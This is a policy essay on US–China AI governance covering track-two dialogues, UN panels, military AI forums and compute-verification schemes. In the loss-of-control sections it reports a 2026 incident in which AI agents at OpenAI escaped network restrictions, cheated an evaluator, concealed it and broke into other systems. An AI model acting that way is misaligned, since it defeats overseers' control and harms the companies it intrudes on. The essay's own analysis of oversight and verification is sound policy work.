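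Public pressure worked unevenly in the Cold War. In June 1982, about a million people rallied in New York for a nuclear weapons freeze. That same month, a few Soviet citizens founded an independent peace group in Moscow, and the authorities soon put one founder in a psychiatric hospital. Even in the United States, the effect of the protests is hard to measure. *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf, 2018) describes the links between the two as possible and indirect.

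Campaigners on AI face a similar imbalance. An American engineer who signs a protest letter may lose her job, but a Chinese engineer who organised one against national policy could face much harsher punishment. Campaigns are therefore likely to slow American companies more than Chinese ones, unless the American government uses the pressure to seek a mutual agreement. Opponents can call this unilateral restraint, and campaigners need a stronger reply than hoping that China will do the same.

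### Who may speak, and who listens

Critics reasonably ask whether the Chinese side of these dialogues is unofficial at all, since most Chinese participants work for state universities, government think tanks or companies that depend on official goodwill. Chinese law also requires foreign non-profits to register with the police and find an official sponsor, so an American foundation can't simply fund an independent group in Beijing.

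Pugwash had the same problem, as the Soviet government tried to control its delegation and use the conferences for propaganda. In Czechoslovakia, Soviet and Communist Party control made independent participation impossible, according to a review published by H-Diplo, a network of diplomatic historians. Yet at a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting missile defences while a Soviet military official argued against it. Rani also thinks that Pugwash owed any influence it had to the Soviet scientists' connections with political leaders. A Chinese professor with a patron in the Politburo is more likely to affect policy than an independent activist, though she may be less free.

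American participants have more freedom, but they may have less influence. A former official from one administration may have few friends in the next. Organisers could invite people close to both political parties, and people the current president trusts, even if they know less about AI.

Security rules also limit what participants can say. American export law can treat telling a foreigner about a controlled technology as an export, although it exempts published research. China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover any data related to national security. A neutral venue helps with visas, but these rules still apply to people abroad. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests discussing safety methods that do little to make AI more capable, such as ways of detecting when a system behaves abnormally. This protects secrets, but participants still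 can't discuss the most important facts about an unreleased model.

Funders can become a liability too. Eaton was friendly with Khrushchev and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, which gave anti-communists a reason to attack Pugwash. Pugwash later dropped him and then struggled to pay its bills. Forrest's fortune comes largely from selling iron ore to China, so the Brookings–Tsinghua talks could face similar criticism. Several funders with different interests would make the talks less vulnerable.

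Talks can also become a substitute for action, because a government under pressure to regulate AI can point to a dialogue and wait. This is a serious risk with official talks, but unofficial ones attract so little attention that they rarely provide much of an excuse. Unofficial talks are also cheap. In 1963 the American branch of Pugwash wanted a budget of $50,000, roughly half a million dollars today, and usually raised about half of that. A bigger drawback than the expense is probably the time they take from the few experts who know both AI and China well.

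### How to tell whether a dialogue changed anything

Researchers can learn little about a dialogue's influence when governments adopt a principle they might have adopted anyway. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a dialogue influenced an official text. If governments would affirm human control of nuclear weapons 70% of the time with that influence and 60% of the time without it, the affirmation should raise her estimate only to 33%. An unusual definition would be much stronger evidence. If governments would adopt it 20% of the time with the influence and 1% of the time without it, seeing it in the official text should raise her estimate to about 90%.

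The coming negotiations offer some chances to apply this test. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua suggests extending the nuclear principle to other strategic weapons, and thinks experts could start working out the definition in track 2 talks. They could also start defining which AI incidents governments must report. If publishing a draft would embarrass anyone, participants could deposit a dated copy with a university library for release in ten years. Historians could then compare it with the official text and with the instructions each government gave its negotiators.

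Researchers would need to study the failures as well as the successes. They should list every recommendation that the US–China dialogues on AI have made since 2019, record which ones the governments adopted, and compare them with proposals by similar experts who never took part. Organisers could also survey participants before and after each meeting. If there were more qualified candidates than seats, organisers could choose participants at random and survey those not chosen too. That would show whether the talks change participants' minds. To learn whether the talks change policy, researchers would still have to interview the officials who wrote it, including those in Beijing.

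## Can scientific panels and international forums advise both sides?

Scientific panels publish their conclusions, so officials in Washington and Beijing can read the same text on the same day. Most officials never learn what is said in unofficial dialogues, which are private. Several panels now advise governments on AI, and governments also discuss it in large forums, some open to every member of the United Nations.

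### How a panel can give rivals the same facts

Suppose American and Chinese officials disagree about whether an American safety test catches dangerous models. If a Chinese laboratory reports that the test misses many of them, American officials may suspect that China just wants to discredit the test. If a panel with experts from both countries reports the same thing, officials on each side can rely on the panel members from their own country.

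For example, suppose the American official initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the test is faulty. She believes a Chinese expert would call it faulty 90% of the time if it were, and 70% of the time if it weren't, so his verdict alone raises her estimate only to 56%. She believes an American expert would call it faulty 80% of the time if it were, and 20% of the time if it weren't. If both experts independently call it faulty, her estimate rises to about 84%, mostly because of the American. A Chinese official with the opposite suspicions would be persuaded mostly by the Chinese expert. The same sentence can therefore persuade both governments, but only if each trusts someone on the panel.

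A panel can also define terms. In Shenzhen, Xi asked that AI always remain under human control, but the Chinese account doesn't define control. The UN's scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The two governments could use that definition for their incident channel without either having to adopt the other's wording.

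Scientists may be able to show that an AI agent can escape from a test, but that evidence can't settle how much risk a government should accept to stay ahead. Some facts could also do harm. In the racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams that know how close the race is have more reason to neglect safety, so a panel that wants to calm the rivalry should probably spend more time on how AI systems fail than on who is winning.

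### The UN's scientific panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. AP (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres picked them from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies reviewed the applications.

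The United States had turned against the project by the time the Assembly voted on his list, on 12 February 2026. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). She also objected that the UN had chosen the members opaquely and that authoritarian governments might influence such bodies. China voted in favour and asked the panel to make capacity-building (helping poorer countries to develop and use AI) a "core issue".

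The two American members are Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota, who works on data mining and high-performance computing, and Martha Palmer, a retired University of Colorado professor who is an expert on how computers represent the meaning of words. The two Chinese members are Song Haitao, who heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, and Wang Jian, a cloud-computing expert at the Chinese Academy of Engineering who founded Alibaba's cloud business. All four are serious researchers, but neither American is best known for work on AI safety or comes from a frontier developer, and the US government opposed the body they sit on. Officials in Washington may not regard them as authoritative.

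Panel members also find it hard to prove that they serve in a personal capacity. In July 2026, according to Xinhua, Song told a UN meeting in Geneva that many developing countries cannot evaluate or audit AI systems, and that China was systematically helping them through the UN. He may well be right, and Xinhua, a Chinese state agency, had reason to emphasise that part of his speech. But a Chinese diplomat would have made the same point, and American critics of the panel will notice. Ukraine abstained in the February vote because of the Russian member, whom it accused of close links to Russian state institutions. Britain urged the members to agree on a procedure for handling disagreements and publish it, which would help with all of these suspicions.

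The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes an annual report and shorter briefs on particular subjects. Its mandate excludes military AI and requires its reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", according to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). No UN body reviews or approves its findings. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, which is slow but makes it harder for them to disown the result. The AI panel can work much faster, but neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to anything it writes.

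The members produced a preliminary report in three months and published it on 1 July 2026. They included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus, co-chair Maria Ressa said in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The report found that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. It also warned that safety tools often depend on the limited test data companies choose to disclose, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*.

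The co-chairs, Ressa and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence, according to Brookings. The National reports that they still urged governments to cooperate more closely and invest in technical expertise.

### The brief on loss of control

On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about a series of events at OpenAI. Between May and July, AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions and communicated across runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into some of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share models. No human directed the individual steps. About 1,200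 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

Bengio said that researchers had long expected loss of control to require three things: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three were present in this case. The simpler lesson the panel drew was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one was that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Better security would largely solve the problem if only the first lesson is right, but if the second is right too, safeguards designed today may fail once agents understand them well enough to plan around them.

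The panel's brief describes how people manage danger in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, but it makes no recommendations and leaves the choice to decision-makers. It also doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen.

The panel drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR (an independent American organisation that tests AI models) and other research. It could examine this incident only because the two companies had been fairly open about it. If agents had escaped from a Chinese laboratory and nobody had reported it, the panel could not have examined the escape. The members acknowledged part of this problem when they wrote that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. Guterres has since asked frontier developers and safety institutes to work with the panel, but they don't have to.

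### What the Geneva Dialogue produced

In August 2025, the General Assembly created a second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the panel's evidence. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than 60 ministers came. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

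The formal result was a summary by the two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, which is not binding and does not need the delegations' agreement. It records wide support for narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, for protecting children and human rights, and for more cooperation. The consultations beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions, in which governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups, such as companies and campaigners, ranked safety first. A forum in which every state has an equal voice will therefore tend to spend its time on access to AI. That is a reasonable priority for most governments, but it does little to reduce mistrust between the United States and China.

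The most practical proposal was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link the many existing AI initiatives without creating a regulator. Costa Rica suggested that groups of countries aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, with shared terms, comparable risk categories and a common form for reporting incidents to one another. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports the approach but says the approach cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China. The two countries could still use a common incident form if others had already tried it.

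The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, but so far it has no mandate to meet after that. In late November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on the panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57. China, India and Brazil voted for it, according to the Russian agency TASS. The United States, Britain and the EU objected, though not all for the same reasons. The EU complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN review before talks on it had begun, and Canada called its objections mainly procedural, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The vote therefore doesn't mean that 57 countries have lost faith in the panel. But a Russian text supporting the panel gives American officials another reason to treat the panel as their opponents' project. The full Assembly was due to vote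 on the draft in December.

### Three other groups of experts

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023. About a hundred experts review the research on what general-purpose AI can do, how it could cause harm and how well safeguards work. The United States and China supported the first full edition, in January 2025. China supported the second, in February 2026, but the United States did not. The report explains the evidence and leaves policy to governments, and it depends largely on what companies and researchers publish. It covers less ground than the UN panel, but in more technical depth.

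The Singapore Consensus is narrower still, covering only which safety problems researchers should work on. The first edition, in 2025, sorted them into three groups: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth, preparing society for failures and misuse. A companion report covers AI agents and compares rules from the United States, China, Singapore and the EU.

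Contributors to the 2026 edition include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. Two people from a Chinese state research academy also contributed, as did people from the safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea. The list includes nobody from the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Everyone contributed as an individual, so their recommendations do not commit their employers. Some contributors presumably know a great deal about unreleased models, but they can't disclose it in a public report.

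The third group is the international network of AI safety institutes, which governments founded in 2024. Its first members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China has never been a member. The members compare testing methods and have run joint tests, partly to find out why two institutes can get different scores from the same model. In late 2025 they dropped "safety" from the name and called it a network for measurement, evaluation and science. They can recommend better tests, but developers can ignore their recommendations.

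Some members of this network see models before the public does. According to Brookings, CAISI has agreements to test unreleased models from the American developers Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. But developers give CAISI this access because it belongs to their own government, and nothing suggests that it shares the results with all the other members, let alone with Beijing.

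Wider membership therefore tends to come with less access to evidence. The UN panel, the Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus all include Chinese experts but have to work without confidential evidence about unreleased models. The institutes, which exclude China, have some of that evidence. Inviting China into their network would not solve the problem, because American companies would then probably share less with the institutes. Outside evaluators might be able to solve it, but a panel that only reads and summarises evidence cannot.

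### Company heads at the Security Council

Developers know the most about unreleased models. On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke at a Security Council meeting convened by France. Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity, and Altman warned that people could "lose control of the future to AI", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei asked governments to agree that nobody should let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing.

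Companies rarely ask governments to restrain them, and doing so makes their warnings more credible in one respect, since rules would burden them too. But rules might burden smaller competitors more, and a Chinese official could suspect that American companies want to stop the race while they are ahead. AsiaOne names no Chinese executive among the speakers. A joint appeal by heads of American and Chinese companies would have been much harder to dismiss.

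The governments' replies were not encouraging. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that fears about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries to promote open-source models, the approach most Chinese developers take. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the Council cannot bind either against its will.

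Amodei and Altman could help the UN panel without the Council by giving it confidential briefings on incidents inside their companies, or by letting it publish more of the test results that it says are missing. That would also show whether they want international scrutiny or only international rules for everybody.

### Military AI

The UN panel cannot advise on military AI, so governments have discussed it elsewhere. The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023, and both the United States and China endorsed the summit's short call to action. South Korea hosted the second summit in September 2024, which produced a longer "blueprint for action" that the United States endorsed but China did not.

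Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña in February 2026. Its text included principles on human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 endorsed it, but the United States and China did not. A note from the Royal Australian Air Force describes the two as "less engaged" at a recent summit on military AI and argues that middle powers now face a strategic choice.

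The UN has discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves, for more than ten years. The talks take place under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. On 21 November 2026, the parties gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

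The conference closed less than two days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to Bessent, the two leaders agreed there that humans should be involved in military decisions. If he is right, the United States accepted that principle in private talks and resisted a binding version of a related principle in the same week.

| Forum and text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023: call to action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
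| Seoul, 2024: blueprint for action | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN committee, 2024: resolution on military AI | Did not oppose or abstain | Did not oppose or abstain |
| A Coruña, 2026: principles | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN weapons conference, 2026: two-year mandate | Did not block; opposed binding rules | Did not block |

The 2024 committee resolution passed by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. It encouraged states to address the risks and share good practice voluntarily.

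China's refusal to endorse the blueprint in Seoul is weaker evidence of its views than it seems. The blueprint mentioned keeping humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons, and two months later Xi affirmed that principle with Biden in Lima, so China apparently had no great objection to that part of the text. It may have disliked other parts, or preferred to make the commitment directly to the United States and get something in return. The summit might have helped a little by circulating the wording, but China evidently did not want to agree to it there.

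### Do they agree only on what costs nothing?

Critics have plenty of evidence for this charge. Bengio and colleagues write that agreeing on research priorities comes "at little to no competitive cost". The great powers stopped endorsing the REAIM texts as these became more specific. Even a sympathetic judge such as Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist who helped to steer the Singapore Consensus, said only that the commitments made at the Delhi summit in February 2026 were "not completely inconsequential", according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026).

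But obligations do not explain everything. The United States voted against the UN panel even though the panel imposes none on it. American officials seem to object to the UN having any role in AI, whatever the text contains. The change between Seoul and A Coruña may also have more to do with Trump replacing Biden than with the wording.

The experts also agreed on some points that were inconvenient for their own side. Chinese developers rely heavily on publishing their models' weights. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, with contributors from Alibaba and ByteDance, warns that users can remove the safeguards from such models fairly easily, and says developers should test before release how a model behaves if someone deliberately retrains it to do harm. American developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, and the report warns that people may struggle to verify that oversight. These are recommendations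 for research, so nobody has had to give anything up for them yet, but they have more substance than polite agreement.

The best evidence that the Safety Report has influenced rules comes from a Brookings discussion in July 2026. Participants said that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and risks to society as a whole) now appear in Chinese AI law. They also said that California's law on frontier AI draws on the report in deciding which incidents companies must disclose. A borrowed set of categories is better evidence than a shared principle, because lawmakers could easily have divided the risks differently. California's law matters more than most states' laws would because it applies to several leading American developers based there, even while the federal government ignores the report.

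This evidence is still second-hand. Brookings published the remarks without naming the speakers, and its summary doesn't specify the Chinese law. Chinese experts helped with the Safety Report, so some of its categories may have come from them. A company can also file its incidents under new headings without changing its behavior.

The events at OpenAI are discouraging evidence about whether scientists' warnings change conduct. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers* (2026), Bengio said in February 2026 that the main new risk since the previous Safety Report was agents that run for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with each other. Three months later, OpenAI's agents began to do much of what he had described. This prominent public warning did not prevent the failure, though the company might have taken even fewer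 precautions without such warnings.

A panel has more effect when governments have already promised to respond to it. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, governments must review their limits at least every four years using scientific assessments. In 1990 they replaced a plan to halve the use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals with a plan to end it. This was easier because industry was developing substitutes, whereas frontier models have no obvious substitute. But the United States and China could easily copy the procedure by agreeing that, within 60 days of each report from a panel they both accept, their officials will meet and say which findings they dispute.

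Agreements that require no concessions can also be useful later. Cold War seismologists asked very little of governments, and their methods were ready when serious talks began. Shared definitions of an AI incident could likewise be ready for later negotiations. But a definition written for today's agents may be out of date in two years, whereas seismic waves did not change while the diplomats waited.

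### What would settle it

The incident channel offers the clearest test of the panels' influence. If Washington and Beijing publish a definition of an AI incident, researchers can check whether it follows the wording of the UN panel, the Safety Report or the Singapore Consensus, and whether that wording appeared there before either government used it. If the governments invent their own terms or leave the word undefined, that would suggest the panels achieve less than their supporters think.

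Influence on researchers is easier to measure. At the next exchange in Singapore, the organisers could ask contributors to rank perhaps 40 research problems and publish the top 20. The experts would consider the problems ranked 18th and 23rd about equally important, but only the first of these would appear in the report. If American and Chinese funding then grew faster for problems just above the cutoff than for those just below it, the report would probably be the reason. One year would give only a rough answer because few problems would fall close to the cutoff, so the organisers would need to repeat this for several editions. They would also need to keep the full ranking private until afterwards.

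The forums' influence on companies should be judged by whether companies do something they would rather not do. For example, Alibaba could try retraining its next open model for harmful purposes before release, as the Singapore Consensus advises, and publish the results. One such case would not prove much, because developers that send people to safety meetings may be more careful to begin with. The evidence would be more persuasive if several American and Chinese developers started this testing soon after their employees had agreed on it, and if those employees could show that their managers had previously refused.

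## Can third parties check what the rivals are doing?

If the United States and China agreed not to train any model above a certain size, each would want proof that the other was keeping to the limit, but neither would want to show its own models, training data or secret sites. An inspector who could see everything inside a data centre could steal a model that cost billions of dollars to build. Both governments might let a Swiss or Singaporean inspector look at things they would hide from each other.

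### Which rules an outsider could check

Rules about the location of AI chips are the easiest to check. Leading chips cost about $30,000 each and come from very few factories, so inspectors can count them and track them from the factory. Limits on the size of training runs are harder to check, but a data centre's chips restrict how many operations it can perform in a given time. Rules about what a model is used for are the hardest to check, because the same model may serve a hospital and an air force, and its owner might adapt it with very little extra training. Counting chips would not show whether either army was keeping to the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions.

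Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, explain how one state could check another's large-scale AI work, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Most of them work at RAND, an American research organisation, and their working paper has not had formal peer review. They assume that operators confidentially declare their large data centres and what they used them for. An inspector then has to establish four things:

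- The operator really did the work it declared.
- That work obeyed the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large job.
- Nobody is hiding other large data centres or stocks of chips.

A cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a secret computing job in a known data centre but only a 20% chance of finding a secret data centre, a cheat would build the secret data centre. A neutral inspectorate that watched only declared sites might therefore achieve very little, however well it watched them.

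In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that governments are closely involved in AI development and that a well-funded state is trying to cheat. This is a demanding test of verification because a state can coordinate its chip designers, data centre operators and security services. Baker and colleagues assume much the same. Scher and Thiergart conclude that most methods need years of research before they can be used, but that inspectors with enough access can often make up for the missing equipment. If they are right, a third party whose inspectors both governments would admit is most valuable now, while the technology is immature.

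### Counting and locating chips

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none were removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins its warnings about AI with the superpowers' 1963 dispute over how many test-ban inspections to allow. The number of visits would matter for data centres too. If a country has 50 data centres and is cheating at one, three random visits have a 6% chance of reaching it and seven have a 14% chance. Random checks of chips inside a data centre work much better. If 2% of the declared chips are missing, checking 150 at random gives a 95% chance of detecting the shortfall.

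Inspectors could also locate chips from a distance. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections, which are fairly well established, and a newer method that measures how quickly a chip responds to a trusted server. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a chip that responds within four thousandths can't be more than 600 kilometres away. A slow response doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because a busy network also causes delays. Anyone who extracted the secret key a chip uses to sign its responses could fake its location.

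A neutral state could run the trusted servers, but they would have to be near the chips. For example, a server in the Swiss embassy in Beijing could help to confirm that chips were in northern China. Using the method to enforce export controls would be useful practice, since American officials already want to know where their country's chips go. But Chinese officials might then come to see the whole method as an American enforcement tool.

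### Checks built into the chips

The first of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe uses security features inside AI chips. One feature, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved software. That software could make the chip keep a signed record of what it trained, for inspectors to compare with the operator's declaration. Another feature, Confidential Computing, can run an agreed test on a secret model and release only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software.

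This layer would reveal the most about what the chips did, but each side would have to trust the other's chip designers. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. Intel reports that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of such technology in 2024. If the existing chips proved unfit, replacing four million of them, roughly the number Nvidia shipped for data centres in 2023, would cost about $120 billion.

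A third party could take apart a random sample of chips, scan them layer by layer under an electron microscope and compare them with the official design. Nvidia and Huawei would have to hand over some of their most valuable secrets, which they might be more willing to share with a neutral laboratory than with each other. Imec, a research centre in Belgium, has much of the expertise, although Belgium's NATO membership could make Beijing wary.

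Engineers could also design chips that stop working unless they are regularly authorized. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, to prevent abuse. But if any two of the United States, China and a neutral state could shut down a chip, the neutral state could side with either country to shut down the other's AI chips. If all three had to agree, a country caught cheating could veto the shutdown of its own chips. Both countries seem much more likely to accept a third party that inspects chips than one that can help shut them down.

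### Devices attached to the chips

The second layer consists of network taps, devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. Analysts would compare the sample with the declared work. Both sides would have to be sure that the taps were accurate and could not leak secrets or sabotage the data centre.

The engineering is difficult. A link between servers can carry about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Links between chips carry far more, and tapping them would mean redesigning the hardware around the chips. Baker and colleagues also say that nobody has worked out how to show from such data that a cluster ran only the declared program. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about a related device, a guarded processor beside each AI chip. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing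 chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another approach, monitoring the link between the data centre and the outside world. The title suggests that the method is meant to work without a processor that both sides trust. If it works, a neutral equipment maker would have less to do, but somebody would still have to check that the data centre had no second link.

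The third layer consists of sensors that measure power, temperature or electromagnetic signals. They are simpler than taps and reveal less about the models, but they are less precise. Besides reading the sensors, inspectors would re-run samples of the declared work on trusted machines. Putting a sensor on every chip would take millions of devices. Using one per server rack would be far cheaper but would make an undeclared job easier to hide.

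A third party could build the monitoring equipment, seal it and keep the records. Britain and Norway offer a precedent for building it. From 2007 they studied how a country without nuclear weapons could help confirm that another had dismantled a warhead. Their engineers jointly designed a radiation detector that measured a secret object but displayed only a green or red light, so Norway could help check the warhead without learning how to build one. A middle power could build sensors with American and Chinese engineers watching, let each side take apart a few chosen at random, and install identical ones in both countries.

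The neutral body could also hold encrypted logs from each data centre, which it would open only in a dispute and with a key from the operator. The operator couldn't change its records after an accusation, and its rival wouldn't see them outside a dispute.

Scher and Thiergart also propose a method that requires less trust than sensors. Engineers could join 128 chips by fast links but connect the group to the rest of the building only by a slow one. The chips could still be used to answer customers' written questions, but not efficiently for a large training run. An inspector would mainly check the cables and would not need to see any code. Many small states could supply such inspectors.

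### People who know

The last three layers depend on people, and Baker and colleagues think they need the least preparation. Whistleblower programmes are the fourth layer. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models, so a large secret project would probably involve many people. If 20 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 64%. A government that chose only loyal staff could reduce each person's chance to 0.5%, and the chance of at least one report to about 10%. AI could also weaken this layer by doing more of the engineers' work.

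Baker and colleagues suggest that employees meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for an employer to isolate someone who wants to talk. A Chinese engineer might find it easier to speak to a Swiss inspector than to an American one, because talking to an American would look more like treason. She would still be taking a terrible risk, and Switzerland could offer her family asylum only if they could leave China.

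In the fifth layer, inspectors interview staff and look for inconsistencies. Inspectors have long used interviews, but nobody knows how well they would work on people who had rehearsed their answers. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct the interviews. Washington would keep control of the inquiry, and Chinese companies would face fewer interviewers with ties to American intelligence.

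National intelligence agencies form the sixth layer. A third party adds least here, because spying doesn't need the other side's consent and few middle powers can do much of it. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies. A neutral body could check the agencies' tips by visiting suspected sites, but it would have to stay independent of them. In the 1990s, American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for its own eavesdropping. Newspapers revealed this in 1999, which badly damaged the inspectors' reputation.

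### A disputed reading

In a hypothetical case, a treaty limits training runs to 10^25 operations, and a declared Chinese data centre has 10,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100. At half their peak speed, the chips could perform about 3.9 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, nearly four times the limit. The operator declares that the chips spent 70% of that time answering customers' questions and 30% idle.

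A busy chip uses about 700 watts and an idle one about 100. The declaration implies that the chips were busy 70% of the time, which would average 520 watts per chip, or 5.2 megawatts in all. The Swiss inspector's sealed meters show 5.8 megawatts, which would mean the chips were busy 80% of the time. In the unexplained 10%, they could have done 3.9 × 10^24 operations, or 39% of the limit.

If the estimate could be wrong by 10% either way, the unexplained share could be anything from almost nothing to about 20%. Even 20% would not be enough for a forbidden run, but the data centre could have done part of such a run and finished it the following quarter, or shared the work with another site. In a data centre with 20,000 chips, the same percentages would allow about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is over the limit, so larger data centres need more precise meters.

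Baker and colleagues list steps an inspector could take when a result is ambiguous: ask for an explanation, investigate further, demand more intrusive checks, call for a temporary pause and finally impose partial penalties. In this case she first compares her meters with a sealed duplicate set. The operator then tells her that customers sent unusually long requests, which used more power than her formula assumed. She can test this by running similar requests on a few of the chips. If the power use matches, she corrects the formula and closes the case.

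The operator might instead say that the extra work was a military secret. The treaty would need to specify in advance whether the operator may refuse to explain, for how long, and whether the inspector should report a refusal as a violation. Without such rules, the inspector could report only that 10% of the chips' time was unexplained and that the true figure might be as high as 20%.

Chinese officials would suspect an American inspector of looking for secrets even if he followed the same steps as a neutral one, and American politicians might announce a violation before he had finished. False alarms would make this worse. Suppose inspectors check 200 data centres each quarter, one of which is cheating. If they catch a cheat 90% of the time and wrongly suspect an honest site 2% of the time, they can expect about four false alarms a quarter, and each suspected site has only about an 18% chance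 of being guilty. A neutral inspector could clear most of the innocent sites before either government accused the other.

A third-party inspector should be able to publish measurements without a vote, so that neither side's friends can block a report, as they could on the Korean armistice commission. Governments could still ignore the findings. By March 2003, UN inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, but the United States invaded that month anyway.

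### What outside investigators have seen

The closest recent example of such an inspection is METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents after they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses more about the terms of the investigation than such reports usually do. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

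The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions beforehand, one of them at OpenAI's request. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. The investigators had to request data from OpenAI rather than retrieve it themselves, and they could not run the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general terms of the engagement. METR says that nothing OpenAI removed without explanation was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

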